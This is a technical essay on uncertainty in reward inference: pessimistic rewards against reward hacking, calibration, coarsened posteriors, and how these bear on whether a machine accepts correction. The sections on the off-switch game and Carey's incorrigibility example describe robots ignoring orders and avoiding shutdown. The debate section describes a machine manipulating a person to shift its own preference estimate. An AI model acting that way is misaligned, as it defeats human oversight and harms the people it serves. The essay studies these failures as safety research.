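Reinforcement learning looks for answers with high scores, and some answers score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers call this reward hacking. A common defence is pessimism, which lowers the reward wherever it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several existing rules from one formula:

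$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right]$$

The average is over the distribution of the reward for one answer, and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier language model. For large τ the formula gives the mean, and for τ near zero it gives the lowest reward that any member of an ensemble assigns. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two at −1. The mean is 1.4 and the minimum −1, and with τ = 1 the formula gives 0.43. If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

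$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}$$

Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks the real uncertainty. With five reward models, the estimate of the variance is off by about 71%. They also cite evidence that the members of an ensemble can share faults. Such faults should be expected when they come from annotators' habits. If all the members learn from labels that favour long answers, they will all give long answers higher scores, and their agreement will look like certainty.

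*Advantage Sign Robustness*, the approach in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), calculates how far the reward model's final-layer weights would have to move before an answer that scores above average would score below it. This distance is the answer's advantage over the average divided by the distance between its features and the average features. The method allows for any movement of the weights within a ball of fixed radius, rather than using a posterior. The paper contrasts this ball with a Bayesian last layer's ellipsoid, which is narrow wherever the data are plentiful.

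### Calibrated about what?

Nearly all published calibration results for reward models concern predictions of labels. Yang and colleagues discarded settings whose predicted probabilities were off by more than 0.05 on average, then ranked the rest by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the recorded preference. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines several grades of calibration for predicted rankings. They found that the calibration of reward models correlates strongly, but not perfectly, with accuracy on a benchmark. They also note that a forecast can be right on average but wrong for each group it covers. If half the annotators choose the longer answer 80% of the time and the other half 40%, a forecast of 60% for everyone meets the weaker grades of calibration.

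Labels that record how confident annotators are would improve this kind of calibration. Hahami and colleagues suggest collecting them, noting that the usual training data record a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same win. But if annotators confidently prefer padded responses, the model would learn to predict confidently that padded responses are better.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result about the goal itself. Its method infers how much a user cares about each of 16 to 29 qualities of a text, then uses the average weights to blend language models that each specialize in one quality. In simulations, the method's 90% intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The weights were drawn from the method's own prior and the choices from its own Bradley–Terry model, so there was no misfit. The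 simulations therefore show that the computation works, but they don't test what happens when the model of the person is wrong. Shen and colleagues also tried the method on language models playing users with described tastes. Those users preferred the blended model to an equal mixture in 64% to 92% of decided comparisons, depending on the task, but they had no true weights against which to check the intervals.

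### Quality and length

None of these papers applies coarsening to a reward model, so the calculations that follow are new. Suppose the reward model's final layer has two features, quality and length. The two answers in every comparison differ by one unit in each feature, and the better answer is also the longer one in half of the comparisons. Readers value a unit of quality at 1 and a unit of length at 0, but the annotators share a habit that adds 0.3 to the log-odds of choosing the longer answer.

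They then pick the better answer 79% of the time when it is longer and 67% when it is shorter. At the true reward, the model predicts 73% in both cases. The misfit is 0.0088 nats, about a third of the misfit caused by the music app's weak default. After 100,000 comparisons with a nearly flat prior, the ordinary posterior weights are 1.000 ± 0.007 for quality and 0.300 ± 0.007 for length, and the length weight is wrong despite its small uncertainty.

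Raising the likelihood to the power ζ changes the precision matrix to

$$H_\zeta = \lambda I + \zeta \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\, u_i u_i^\top$$

Coarsening leaves the prior's contribution unchanged and shrinks the data's contribution by the same factor in every direction. The factor appears in the same place in Miller and Dunson's formulas for linear regression. With α = 1/δ, about 113, the full set of comparisons counts as only about 113 comparisons, and both standard deviations grow thirtyfold, to 0.21. The 95% interval for length, −0.12 to 0.72, now contains the true value of zero. The interval for quality, which was already correct, now runs from 0.58 to 1.42.

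Suppose a slower way of writing answers raises quality by one unit but has drawbacks equivalent to losing 0.9 units of reward. The slower method is worth using. The ordinary posterior assigns that conclusion a probability close to 100%, while the coarsened posterior assigns it 68%.

The loss also shows up in training with a pessimistic reward (τ = 0.1) measured relative to an average answer. Under the ordinary posterior, this reward keeps rising with length until an answer is about 570 units longer than average, so pessimism does almost nothing to stop padding. The coarsened posterior is much better at this, because the reward peaks at 0.65 units above average length. But the reward for quality now peaks at 2.2 units above average, so the language model would be penalized for getting any better than that.

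Many developers already widen their intervals uniformly. In Yang and colleagues' framework, an interval extends a chosen number of standard deviations to either side of the estimate, and a multiplier of 30 would widen the intervals for the two weights here about as much as coarsening does. In directions that the data hardly cover, the multiplier still widens the interval, whereas a coarsened posterior is never wider than the prior.

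Using a fixed ball around the weights, as in the method based on advantages, gives a different result in this example. An answer that is one unit longer than average, and otherwise average, loses its advantage if the weights move by 0.3, while an answer that is one unit better loses its advantage only if they move by 1. A ball of radius 0.5 would therefore leave the first answer's advantage in doubt, but not the second's, however many comparisons there were. But this is because the length weight is small, and the ball would leave the same doubt about a real but minor preference, such as a weight of 0.3 for politeness.

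### A prior that length is worth nothing

Uniform coarsening can do better if the analyst suspects that some features have no value and chooses a prior that reflects this. Miller and Dunson's regression experiment used such a prior, which gave each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero. In their simulation, the target was a slightly curved function of a single variable, but the model assumed a straight line. As with the time series, ordinary inference tends to add terms to make up for what the model lacks, and coarsening discourages this.

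Suppose the prior gives the length weight a probability of one half of being exactly zero, and otherwise a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ordinary posterior still rules out zero by hundreds of orders of magnitude. With α = 113, the coarsened posterior gives zero a probability of about 65%, and the average length weight falls from 0.3 to about 0.1. The same prior on the quality weight would do no harm, because zero would have a posterior probability of only about 0.02%.

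Here coarsening moves the estimate towards the truth, as it did for the nearly fair coin. But the prior has to single out length, and the features inside a language model aren't labelled. Length may be spread over hundreds of them, mixed with qualities that readers do want, such as detail. The developer would have to measure length separately and add it to the final layer as its own feature.

### Separate powers

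Miller and Dunson's suggestion of coarsening different parts of the likelihood by different amounts offers another reply. If the comparisons come from several sources, the posterior becomes

$$P(w \mid \text{data}) \propto P(w) \prod_{k} \prod_{i \in \text{source } k} P(c_i \mid w)^{\zeta_k}, \qquad \zeta_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_k + n_k}$$

where $c_i$ is the annotator's choice in comparison $i$, and $n_k$ is the number of comparisons from source $k$.

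Suppose the developer has another 10,000 comparisons between answers of equal length. The length habit can't affect these, so the developer leaves their likelihood at a power of 1 and coarsens only the original 100,000, with α = 113. The quality weight is then 1.00 ± 0.02, and the length weight is still 0.30 ± 0.21. If the developer instead pooled all 110,000 and matched a single α to their average misfit, the uncertainty in the quality weight would return to ± 0.20.

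The split works because one set of comparisons carries no information about length. A power cannot be applied to the length feature alone, because every comparison's likelihood depends on both features. To widen the uncertainty in only the length weight, the developer has to add the habit to the model as an unknown with its own prior. If the developer expects the habit to be around zero, give or take 0.3, the length weight becomes 0.30 ± 0.30 and the quality weight stays as precise as in the ordinary analysis.

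| Analysis | Quality weight (truth: 1) | Length weight (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 ± 0.007 | 0.300 ± 0.007 |
| Coarsened, α = 113 | 1.00 ± 0.21 | 0.30 ± 0.21 |
| Separate powers, with 10,000 equal-length pairs at full power | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.21 |
| Habit added as an unknown | 1.000 ± 0.007 | 0.30 ± 0.30 |

With separate powers, the pessimistic reward for quality peaks at about 200 units instead of 2.2, while the reward for length still peaks below 1. The developer therefore keeps nearly all the protection against padding with little downside.

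The powers can't be learned from the data in this case. Blei and colleagues (2016) raise the likelihood of each observation to its own power and infer these powers along with the parameters, so that observations which don't match the model count for less. This helps with careless annotators or corrupted records, but here a length weight of 0.3 explains all 100,000 comparisons, so none of them would be downweighted. Reweighting left the weight of the coffee buyer's purchases unchanged for the same reason.

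The developer therefore needs outside knowledge, starting with which comparisons a habit can affect. For length, the developer can find this out easily by counting words. Flattery and a confident tone are much harder, because someone must first notice the habit and then find pairs that are equally flattering or equally confident.

The developer also has to know whether the sources share their errors. If the 100,000 comparisons arrive in ten files of 10,000 and each file gets its own α of 113, together they count as about 1,120 comparisons. The length weight becomes 0.30 ± 0.07, and its 95% interval again excludes the true value. The ten files should share one α because the same habit affects all of them. They would not need to if they came from ten groups of annotators with unrelated habits, because the groups' errors would partly cancel out.

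Finally, the developer needs to know how large the habit is. One could measure it by showing annotators two copies of the same answer, one padded with worthless filler. With the habit described here, they would pick the padded copy 57% of the time. A thousand such pairs would give an estimate of 0.30 ± 0.06, and subtracting it would leave a length weight of 0.00 ± 0.06, which is better than any row of the table. This assumes the filler is worthless. If readers find it slightly annoying, the test will understate the habit. The estimate also has to hold for ordinary answers, where extra length often comes with extra content and annotators may find it harder to separate the two.

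## A machine deciding whether to accept correction

A machine that infers a person's goals usually also acts on them, so its confidence affects whether it lets her stop it. If the machine is almost certain that she wants what it is about to do, any attempt to stop it looks like a mistake, and the machine expects to gain little by waiting for her approval. Ordinary Bayesian inference can make the machine this certain of the wrong reward.

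### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot with a plan worth $U$ to a person. The robot has only a probability distribution over $U$. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. If she always decides correctly, the gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

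$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

Suppose the robot's plan has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average. Waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.9, because she would stop the plan in the bad case, so the gain from waiting is 0.5. This gain is never negative, and it is zero only if the robot is sure whether the plan is good or bad.

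Real people make mistakes. Write π(U) for the probability that she lets a plan of value $U$ go ahead. If the robot's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain becomes

$$\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(\text{correction})$$

where π′ is how steeply her approval rises with $U$, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if her decisions had nothing to do with $U$, like a lightning strike. A robot that is certain of $U$ has no first term, so it waits only for someone who never makes a mistake. That can be the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human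 error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The game assumes that the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

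### How much coarsening adds

None of this work considers coarsening, so the calculations that apply it here are new. Suppose the jazz listener's music assistant can play jazz at once, leave pop on, or suggest jazz and wait for her answer. Pop is worth 0, so $U$ is her reward difference Δ. With the weak default and 10,000 recorded choices, the ordinary posterior was 0.5 ± 0.02 and the coarsened posterior, with α = 36, was 0.5 ± 0.35. For a normal posterior and a person who decides perfectly, the gain from waiting is

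$$\sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma) - |\mu|\,\Phi(-|\mu|/\sigma)$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. The ordinary posterior gives a gain below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The coarsened posterior gives about 0.011 (using the unrounded standard deviation, 0.344). Coarsening therefore creates a reason to defer, but a small one. If the interruption costs the listener 0.02, a fiftieth of what jazz is worth to her, the assistant will play jazz without asking.

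The gain is larger for close decisions. The jazz ticket costs 0.8 more than the pop ticket, so its estimated net value is −0.3, and the coarsened gain from asking is 0.036. The true gain would be 0.2, because she does want the ticket.

The strong default is more worrying because it moves the peak to −0.5, so the assistant leaves pop on even though she prefers jazz. With α = 36, the estimated gain from asking is again 0.011, but the true gain is 1. With α = 3.7, which matches the larger misfit, the estimate rises to about 0.2.

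These figures apply only if her answer is always right. If the assistant models her answers with β = 1, like her everyday choices, waiting has an expected loss of 0.16 with the weak default, because she would often turn down jazz that she wanted. With α = 36, waiting is worthwhile only if the β for her answers is above about 8.5. A β that high may be realistic, since a direct question has no default to overcome, but the designer has to build it into the model.

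### Errors that remove the incentive

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study robots that learn the reward from a person's orders in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They prove that if the model is right and the person sometimes errs, a robot that acts on the average reward under its posterior does better than one that always obeys. As the robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person.

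In further simulations, the robots had the wrong model. Each round offered ten actions, described by ten random features, and the robot acted on its maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward. Robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did as well as possible in the long run. A wrong value of β made no difference, because it only rescaled the estimate. It can matter for a robot that uses the posterior average, because β affects how much weight the data get relative to the prior.

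Coarsening would not have made the robots with missing features more obedient, because they act on the peak of the likelihood, and coarsening does not move that peak.

Milli and colleagues instead suggest having the robot check whether it is missing a feature. A maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, because some candidate reward nearly always makes that order optimal. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and calculates what share of them it would have followed if each had been the first. If the share is well below 1, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

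Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that other errors can defeat such safeguards. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the robot considers both equally likely before she gives an order. But there is a 10% chance that a programming mistake has reversed a sign, so the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot then prefers the risky action whatever θ is, and ignores her order. In 5% of games she loses 50 as a result, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the 2 she could gain at best. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that shutting down would be a loss.

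No value of α would help either. Coarsening spreads probability over θ, but the same action is best under both values of θ. The robot gains nothing by deferring when the same action is best under every candidate reward, however unsure it is about which reward is right.

Carey next considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown commands. The person can then earn 0.9 on average, but the losses return if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the rule applies. Compensating the robot for shutting down works if the robot does slightly worse by avoiding the button than by leaving it alone, but fails if it does even slightly better. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module in a system with no incentive to remove it.

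Other papers question the approach more broadly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that is already trying to maximize the person's reward, which nobody knows how to guarantee. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that even such a machine may resist shutdown if it has information the person lacks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points to a design by Thornley that needs no uncertainty about goals, because the machine has no preference between shorter and longer runs.

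### Little reason to keep watching

Waiting for an answer is one way to learn about the listener, and watching more of her choices is another. Under coarsening, one more choice raises the effective sample size by about

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{(\alpha+n)^2}$$

With α = 36 and 10,000 past choices, one more choice counts as about 0.00001 of an observation. Another 10,000 choices would add only 0.06 of an observation in total. The assistant therefore stays unsure of the person's goals, but calculates that watching further has almost no value.

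That is correct if the same default affects every future choice. But suppose she makes 100 choices on a friend's app that has no default. If these are pooled with her other choices, they add only about 0.001 of an observation, but if they are given their own α of 36, they count as 26 observations, enough to learn a good deal about her preference.

The assistant can also create the data that mislead it. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes machines that learn from the results of their own actions through a misspecified model. Such a machine can keep repeating an action if the action produces data whose best-fitting explanation makes that action look best. For example, if the assistant concludes that the listener prefers pop because of the strong default, it may keep pop as the default, and she will keep making the same misleading choices. Coarsening preserves some doubt,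 but the assistant has no reason to try another default if it expects to learn nothing.

### A stop command among 10,000 choices

Suppose the assistant puts on jazz and the listener tells it to stop. According to the assistant's model, she is about 150 times as likely to do this if she prefers pop, so the command provides 5 nats of evidence. If the assistant adds the command to the coarsened likelihood as observation number 10,001, the command's likelihood is raised to the power 0.0036, and it counts as 0.02 nats. The table shows the effect with the weak default, and its last column treats repeated commands as independent.

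| Analysis | Probability that she prefers jazz, before the command | After one command | Commands needed to favour pop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | almost 1 | almost 1 | about 60 |
| Coarsened, one pool | 93% | 93% | about 140 |
| Coarsened, commands at full weight | 93% | 8% | 1 |

When the coarsened assistant pools her command with her old choices, it becomes harder to correct than the ordinary assistant, even though it started out less sure of her goals. It was less sure because it discounted the choices, and it discounts the command just as heavily.

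Even when a machine gives a person's ordinary actions full weight, they can be too weak as evidence to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape she wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape could take a block at the side or on top. If she places one at the side, the odds in favour of her shape at most double, however rational the robot assumes she is. So if the robot initially gave the other shape a probability above two thirds, it completes that shape whatever she does.

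Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume a person chooses her moves partly to inform it. Suppose she is building one of two shapes, and a block at the side would fit either shape, while a block on top would fit only one. If she wanted the shape with a block on top, she would put the block there to avoid confusion. When she puts it at the side, the robot can therefore infer that she wants the other shape. Critics of such methods worry that people may not be trying to teach the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the assumption still makes the robot more responsive to what people do.

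The simplest fix for coarsened inference is to treat commands as a separate source of evidence with its own power, as with the equal-length comparisons used to train a reward model. With α = 36 for commands, a single command has a power of 36/37. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly separates the two kinds of evidence. In its version of the game, the person sends a shutdown instruction alongside her other preferences, and neither may depend on the other.

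The designer still has to decide what counts as a command. If the listener skips a jazz song, she may be correcting the assistant or may just be tired of the song. If every skip counts at nearly full weight, thousands of skips could make the assistant overconfident again. Five stop commands in one minute may also reflect a single mistake. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the shutdown button with any request to shut down, and specifies when the machine must comply, because the right response can vary. Milli and colleagues give the example of a car that should let its owner take over if it is driving too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

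### Planning with a coarsened posterior

To decide whether to ask a question, a machine has to predict what it will believe after hearing the answer. In ordinary Bayesian inference, its present probability equals the average of its possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This property, called conservation of expected evidence, is why free information never looks harmful in advance. A coarsened posterior lacks it because each new observation reduces the weight of the earlier ones.

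In the coffee buyer example, if Δ is either 1 or −1, with equal prior probability, and β = α = 1, then the coarsened probability that she prefers coffee is 62% after one coffee. A second coffee would raise it to 66%, and a tea would lower it to 50%. The machine gives a second coffee a probability of 56%, so it expects its confidence to fall to 59% on average.

If it serves her coffee now, the expected reward is 0.24 higher than for tea. If it first watches another purchase and then serves whichever drink looks better, the expected advantage is only 0.18, judged by the beliefs it will hold at the time. Watching appears to do harm even though it carries no penalty, so the machine would choose not to watch. The argument for deferring in the off-switch game depends on this never happening.

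A planner that uses a coarsened posterior therefore needs a rule for when to recalculate the weights. One workaround is to treat the current coarsened posterior as a fixed prior while planning, and to give full weight to the answers to any new questions. The estimates above of the gain from waiting use this method. But if the machine repeats the procedure after every answer, it gradually loses the protection that coarsening provides, as in the coin example.

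### A debate about updating

Conservation of expected evidence is also central to a forum debate, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* Armstrong argues there that choosing a prior over preferences solves very little, because nearly all the difficulty lies in the rule that connects behaviour to preferences. If the rule is that people know what they want and choose it with some random error, a machine could give someone heroin, observe that she asks for more, and conclude that she likes it. If the machine can predict this response, giving her heroin may even be the best policy under that rule.

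A critic replies that this kind of manipulation requires a fixed estimator that infers the reward and a separate, more capable planner that tries to get a high score from it. In an assistance game, a single system maximizes a reward that is unknown but fixed from the start. Its current beliefs equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later, so it cannot expect any action to push them in a convenient direction. It might still give her heroin as a test and draw the wrong conclusion, but it would not do so to bias its estimate.

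Armstrong answers that the machine does not have to recognize anything as manipulation. If its rule implies that a person who asks for heroin wants it, and the machine predicts that she will ask, it will treat giving her heroin as an efficient way to satisfy her. The critic accepts that a wrong model can lead to bad behaviour, and that the assistance game does not allow for preferences that change during the game.

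Coarsening weakens the critic's defence, because a planner that scores its actions by a later coarsened estimate can expect to shift that estimate by choosing what to observe. The coffee example is a mild case, in which the machine does better by not observing. Coarsening also does not answer Armstrong's main objection, because α sets how much weight the machine gives to the rule connecting behaviour to preferences but cannot improve that rule.

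## Choosing the amount of coarsening and checking coverage

The examples so far have mostly set α to 1/δ. That requires knowing the misfit, and therefore the true reward, which is what the analyst is trying to find. Statisticians have proposed several ways to choose α from data or background knowledge, and several more to choose the power ζ directly. A power of ζ applied to *n* choices corresponds to α = *n*ζ/(1 − ζ), so the two are easy to compare.

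### Four strategies for α

Miller and Dunson suggest four strategies for choosing α, and the one they use most is a calibration curve. The analyst computes the coarsened posterior for many values of α and records how well the parameters fit the data (the posterior average of the log-likelihood) and how complex they are (the average number of clusters, for example). The analyst then plots fit against complexity and picks the α at which the fit stops rising steeply and further gains start to require more complexity.

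For the coin, complexity is the posterior probability that the coin is unfair. With a million flips and 51% heads, the fit improves sharply until α reaches about 2,500 and then levels off. Any α from about 1,200 to 4,000 gives similar results. With exactly 50% heads, the curve points to α = ∞, which means no coarsening. It also points to α = ∞ with 75% heads, because no α gives both a good fit and a low probability that the coin is unfair. Miller and Dunson consider this sensible, since a small disturbance could hardly make a fair coin show 75% heads. But if a large disturbance did, someone who chose α from the curve would wrongly conclude that the coin is unfair.

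The curve also takes a lot of computation, because every point on it needs its own posterior. Li and colleagues note that it takes dozens of runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual simulation method for sampling from a posterior. On the blood samples, coarsening took 30 hours and their own method took two, with the same average accuracy. Using the curve to choose α can also give wrong answers in simple problems. When they chose α at the bend of the curve in simulations with two skewed clusters, coarsening sometimes found three.

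Another strategy is to use prior knowledge, as in the coin example, where the team expected shifts of about 0.02. For two-option choices, a bias that shifts the log-odds by *b* produces a misfit of roughly

$$\delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)\, b^2$$

An analyst who expects shifts of about 0.5 in choices like the jazz listener's would therefore set α to about 40. Miller and Dunson also suggest, as a rule of thumb, setting α to *N* to tolerate disturbances that would take at least *N* observations to detect. The resulting α depends on what counts as detection, since a shift of 0.5 equals one standard error after about 20 choices and two after about 80.

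They stress that a more cautious prior cannot replace coarsening. If the unknown is someone's height, the prior describes what the analyst believed before seeing any evidence, while α describes how far to trust a particular kind of evidence, such as a photograph or the person's own report. In reward inference, too, α is a property of the source of the choices, not of the goal behind them.

The analyst can also try to estimate the discrepancy by fitting the model, generating artificial data from it and measuring how far those data are from the real data. Miller and Dunson did not do this in their examples because KL divergence is hard to estimate for continuous data. They say the strategy suits disturbances that the model cannot reproduce.

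The last strategy is sensitivity analysis, which reports results for a range of α values instead of a single value. For the weak default and 10,000 choices, the probability that the jazz ticket is worth its extra cost is about a third with α = 10, 19% with α = 36 and 7% with α = 100. The answer depends on α, and the analyst still has to decide which values are plausible.

### Choosing the power from the data

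Peter Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm chooses the power by testing predictions. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) describes its steps. For each candidate power, the analyst goes through the data one observation at a time, computes the power posterior from the observations so far, draws parameters from it, and records their average log loss in predicting the next observation. The algorithm selects the power with the lowest total loss. This requires a new posterior for every observation and every candidate power, which can make it impractical for models whose posteriors are slow to compute.

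Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, match amounts of information instead. Their measure of how much an observation $x$ would teach the analyst is the squared slope of its log-likelihood, averaged over the prior:

$$I(x) = \int \pi(\theta)\, \|\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\|^2\, d\theta$$

The analyst fits the model by maximum likelihood, averages $I(x)$ over data that the fitted model would generate, and divides the result by the average of $I(x)$ over the real data. The power is the square root of this ratio. If the real data are more scattered than data from the fitted model, each observation seems too informative, and the power falls below 1.

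Their test used 1,000 counts with mean 3.33 and variance 14.44, and a Poisson model, which assumes that the mean and variance are equal. With their prior, the formula gives a power of about 0.68 in large samples. This is better than 1, but a 95% interval for the mean would need a power of about 0.23 for correct coverage. At 0.68, it would cover the mean only about 75% of the time.

Syring and Martin (2018), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, aim at coverage directly. Their algorithm uses the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the observed data with replacement:

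1. Draw a few hundred bootstrap data sets, each as large as the original.
2. For a trial power, compute a 95% posterior region from each of them.
3. Count how many of these regions contain the estimate from the original data.
4. Raise the power if more than 95% do, lower it if fewer do, and repeat from step 2 until the share is close to 95%.

In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, where the model's standard deviation is 1 and the true one is 2, the right power is 1/4, which doubles the width of the interval.

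Syring and Martin compared three of these methods on 5,000 simulated data sets of 50 observations each. The regression model assumed that the noise had constant variance, but the actual variance depended on the predictors.

| Method | Average power | Coverage of 95% intervals, across four coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 1 | 87% to 94% |
| Bootstrap calibration | 0.80 | 93% to 98% |
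| SafeBayes | 0.77 | 92% to 96% |
| Holmes and Walker's formula | 1.29 | 80% to 91% |

SafeBayes did about as well as the bootstrap, although its chosen power varied three times as much between data sets. Holmes and Walker's formula gave a power above 1, which narrowed intervals that were already too narrow.

Zafar and Nicholls propose a rule that needs less computation. It uses predictive checks, which test whether a fitted model would generate data like those observed. For each candidate power, the analyst draws parameters from the power posterior, simulates a data set from each draw, and compares the log-likelihood of the real data with those of the simulated data sets. If the model has overfitted, the real data look unusually probable. Lowering the power makes them look less probable, and eventually unusually improbable. The rule selects the lowest power that a test at the 10% level does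 not reject.

They developed the rule for a model of how word meanings change over time, for which the other methods were too slow. The rule predicted better than the ordinary posterior in every example they studied, but they call the work exploratory and say that cases where the rule fails are easy to construct.

### Faster calibration

The bootstrap method is slow because it needs a new posterior for every bootstrap data set at every trial power. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) presents a method that avoids most of this work. The method samples from one posterior, then gives the original observations random weights that add up to *n* instead of drawing new data sets. It reweights the existing posterior draws to approximate the posterior under those observation weights and a different power. It takes a new posterior sample only when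 a few draws have most of the total weight of the draws.

In a regression with 500 observations, Sugasawa's method took 8 seconds, compared with 160 for the original algorithm, and both had coverage of 96% to 97%. In a classification problem with 500 sets of random weights, it took 12 seconds instead of about three hours. Sugasawa gives a heuristic justification for the method but no formal guarantee of coverage at the chosen power.

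The speed makes it practical to give each group of observations its own power. In simulations with 15 observations per group and different amounts of contamination, a single shared power gave coverage of about 98%. Separate powers gave about 93%, because 15 observations are too few to choose a power reliably. Sugasawa therefore pulls each group's power towards the shared one, and pulls it further when the estimate of that group's power is less certain. This gave coverage of 95% to 96%, with intervals 15% to 24% shorter than under the shared power. The same approach could suit reward inference from many people who have each made only a few choices.

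The chosen power also depends on what the intervals have to cover. On the same heart-disease data, Syring and Martin obtained a power of about 0.09, while Sugasawa obtained about 0.26 with an implementation of their algorithm. Part of the difference may be because Sugasawa averages coverage over the separate coefficients, while Syring and Martin require one region to contain all of them.

### What the theory guarantees

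Miller (2021), in *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors*, studies distributions of the form

$$\pi_n(\theta) \propto \pi(\theta)\, e^{-n f_n(\theta)}$$

where $f_n$ can be almost any measure of how badly θ fits the data. If $f_n$ settles on a fixed function with a single, clearly curved minimum, then under some further conditions the posterior concentrates at that minimum and becomes approximately normal. The curvature at the minimum determines the posterior's width. Its intervals have the right coverage if that width matches the amount by which the estimate varies from sample to sample.

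The match often fails. A composite likelihood, for example, multiplies the probabilities of small pieces of the data, such as pairs of observations, as though the pieces were independent. Miller shows that under fairly general conditions this likelihood still leads to the true parameter if the underlying model is right, but the coverage is usually wrong without an adjustment.

A single power can make that adjustment only in special cases. Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, compare two matrices. One, $J$, is the curvature of the average loss. The other, $K$, is the covariance of the loss's slope from one observation to the next. With a power of ζ, the covariances are

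$$\text{posterior: } \frac{1}{n\zeta} J^{-1} \qquad\qquad \text{sampling: } \frac{1}{n} J^{-1} K J^{-1}$$

These are equal only if $K = J/\zeta$, which requires $K$ to be a multiple of $J$. With one unknown, it always is. With two, it may not be. Suppose a music app records each of a listener's choices between jazz and pop once, but mistakenly records each choice between folk and pop twice. The preference for jazz then needs a power of 1 and the preference for folk needs a power of 1/2, so any shared power is wrong for at least one of them. Tamano and Tomo instead stretch the posterior draws by a matrix, which can change each direction by a different amount. They prove that in large samples this gives the right coverage at any power within a fixed range.

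These guarantees don't carry over to coarsening with a fixed α. With ζ = α/(α + *n*), the function $f_n$ flattens toward zero as data accumulate, so its minimum has no curvature in the limit and Miller's conditions fail. The coarsened posterior keeps its width while the estimate converges, so its intervals eventually contain the best-fitting parameter in almost every sample, which is too often by the usual standard. The extra width is useful only if the target is the true parameter, and neither theory applies to that target when it differs from the best-fitting parameter.

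### Misfit that the choices cannot show

Suppose one listener has Δ = 1 and an app with the weak default, and another has Δ = 0.5 and no default. Both play jazz 62% of the time, and their choices have the same probability distribution, so any rule that sets α from the choices alone must treat them alike. With α = 36, the first listener's interval contains her true preference, but the second listener's is far wider than it needs to be. With α = ∞, the second listener's interval is right, while the first listener's misses her true preference by 24 standard deviations.

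Most of the rules above treat both as the second listener, because the model reproduces a 62% share perfectly at Δ = 0.5:

- The calibration curve has no bend, because every value of Δ is equally complex. The fit improves all the way to α = ∞.
- The estimated discrepancy between the real choices and those from the fitted model is zero, apart from sampling noise.
- SafeBayes prefers the highest power on its list, if the list stops at 1. Over *n* choices, the average total loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by about ½(1 + 1/ζ) log *n*. For 10,000 choices, that is 9 nats at full power and 14 at half power.
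- Holmes and Walker's formula gives exactly 1 in every sample. The variance of two-option data depends only on their average, which the fitted model matches.
- Bootstrap calibration gives about 1, because the ordinary intervals already contain 0.5 about 95% of the time.

The predictive check behaves differently but is no more helpful. At full power it finds nothing wrong. The rule nevertheless keeps lowering the power until the check objects, and with a flat prior it stops only when the 10,000 choices count for fewer than two. It does this for both listeners, so the amount of coarsening has nothing to do with the default. (The rule's authors intended it for models already known to overfit.)

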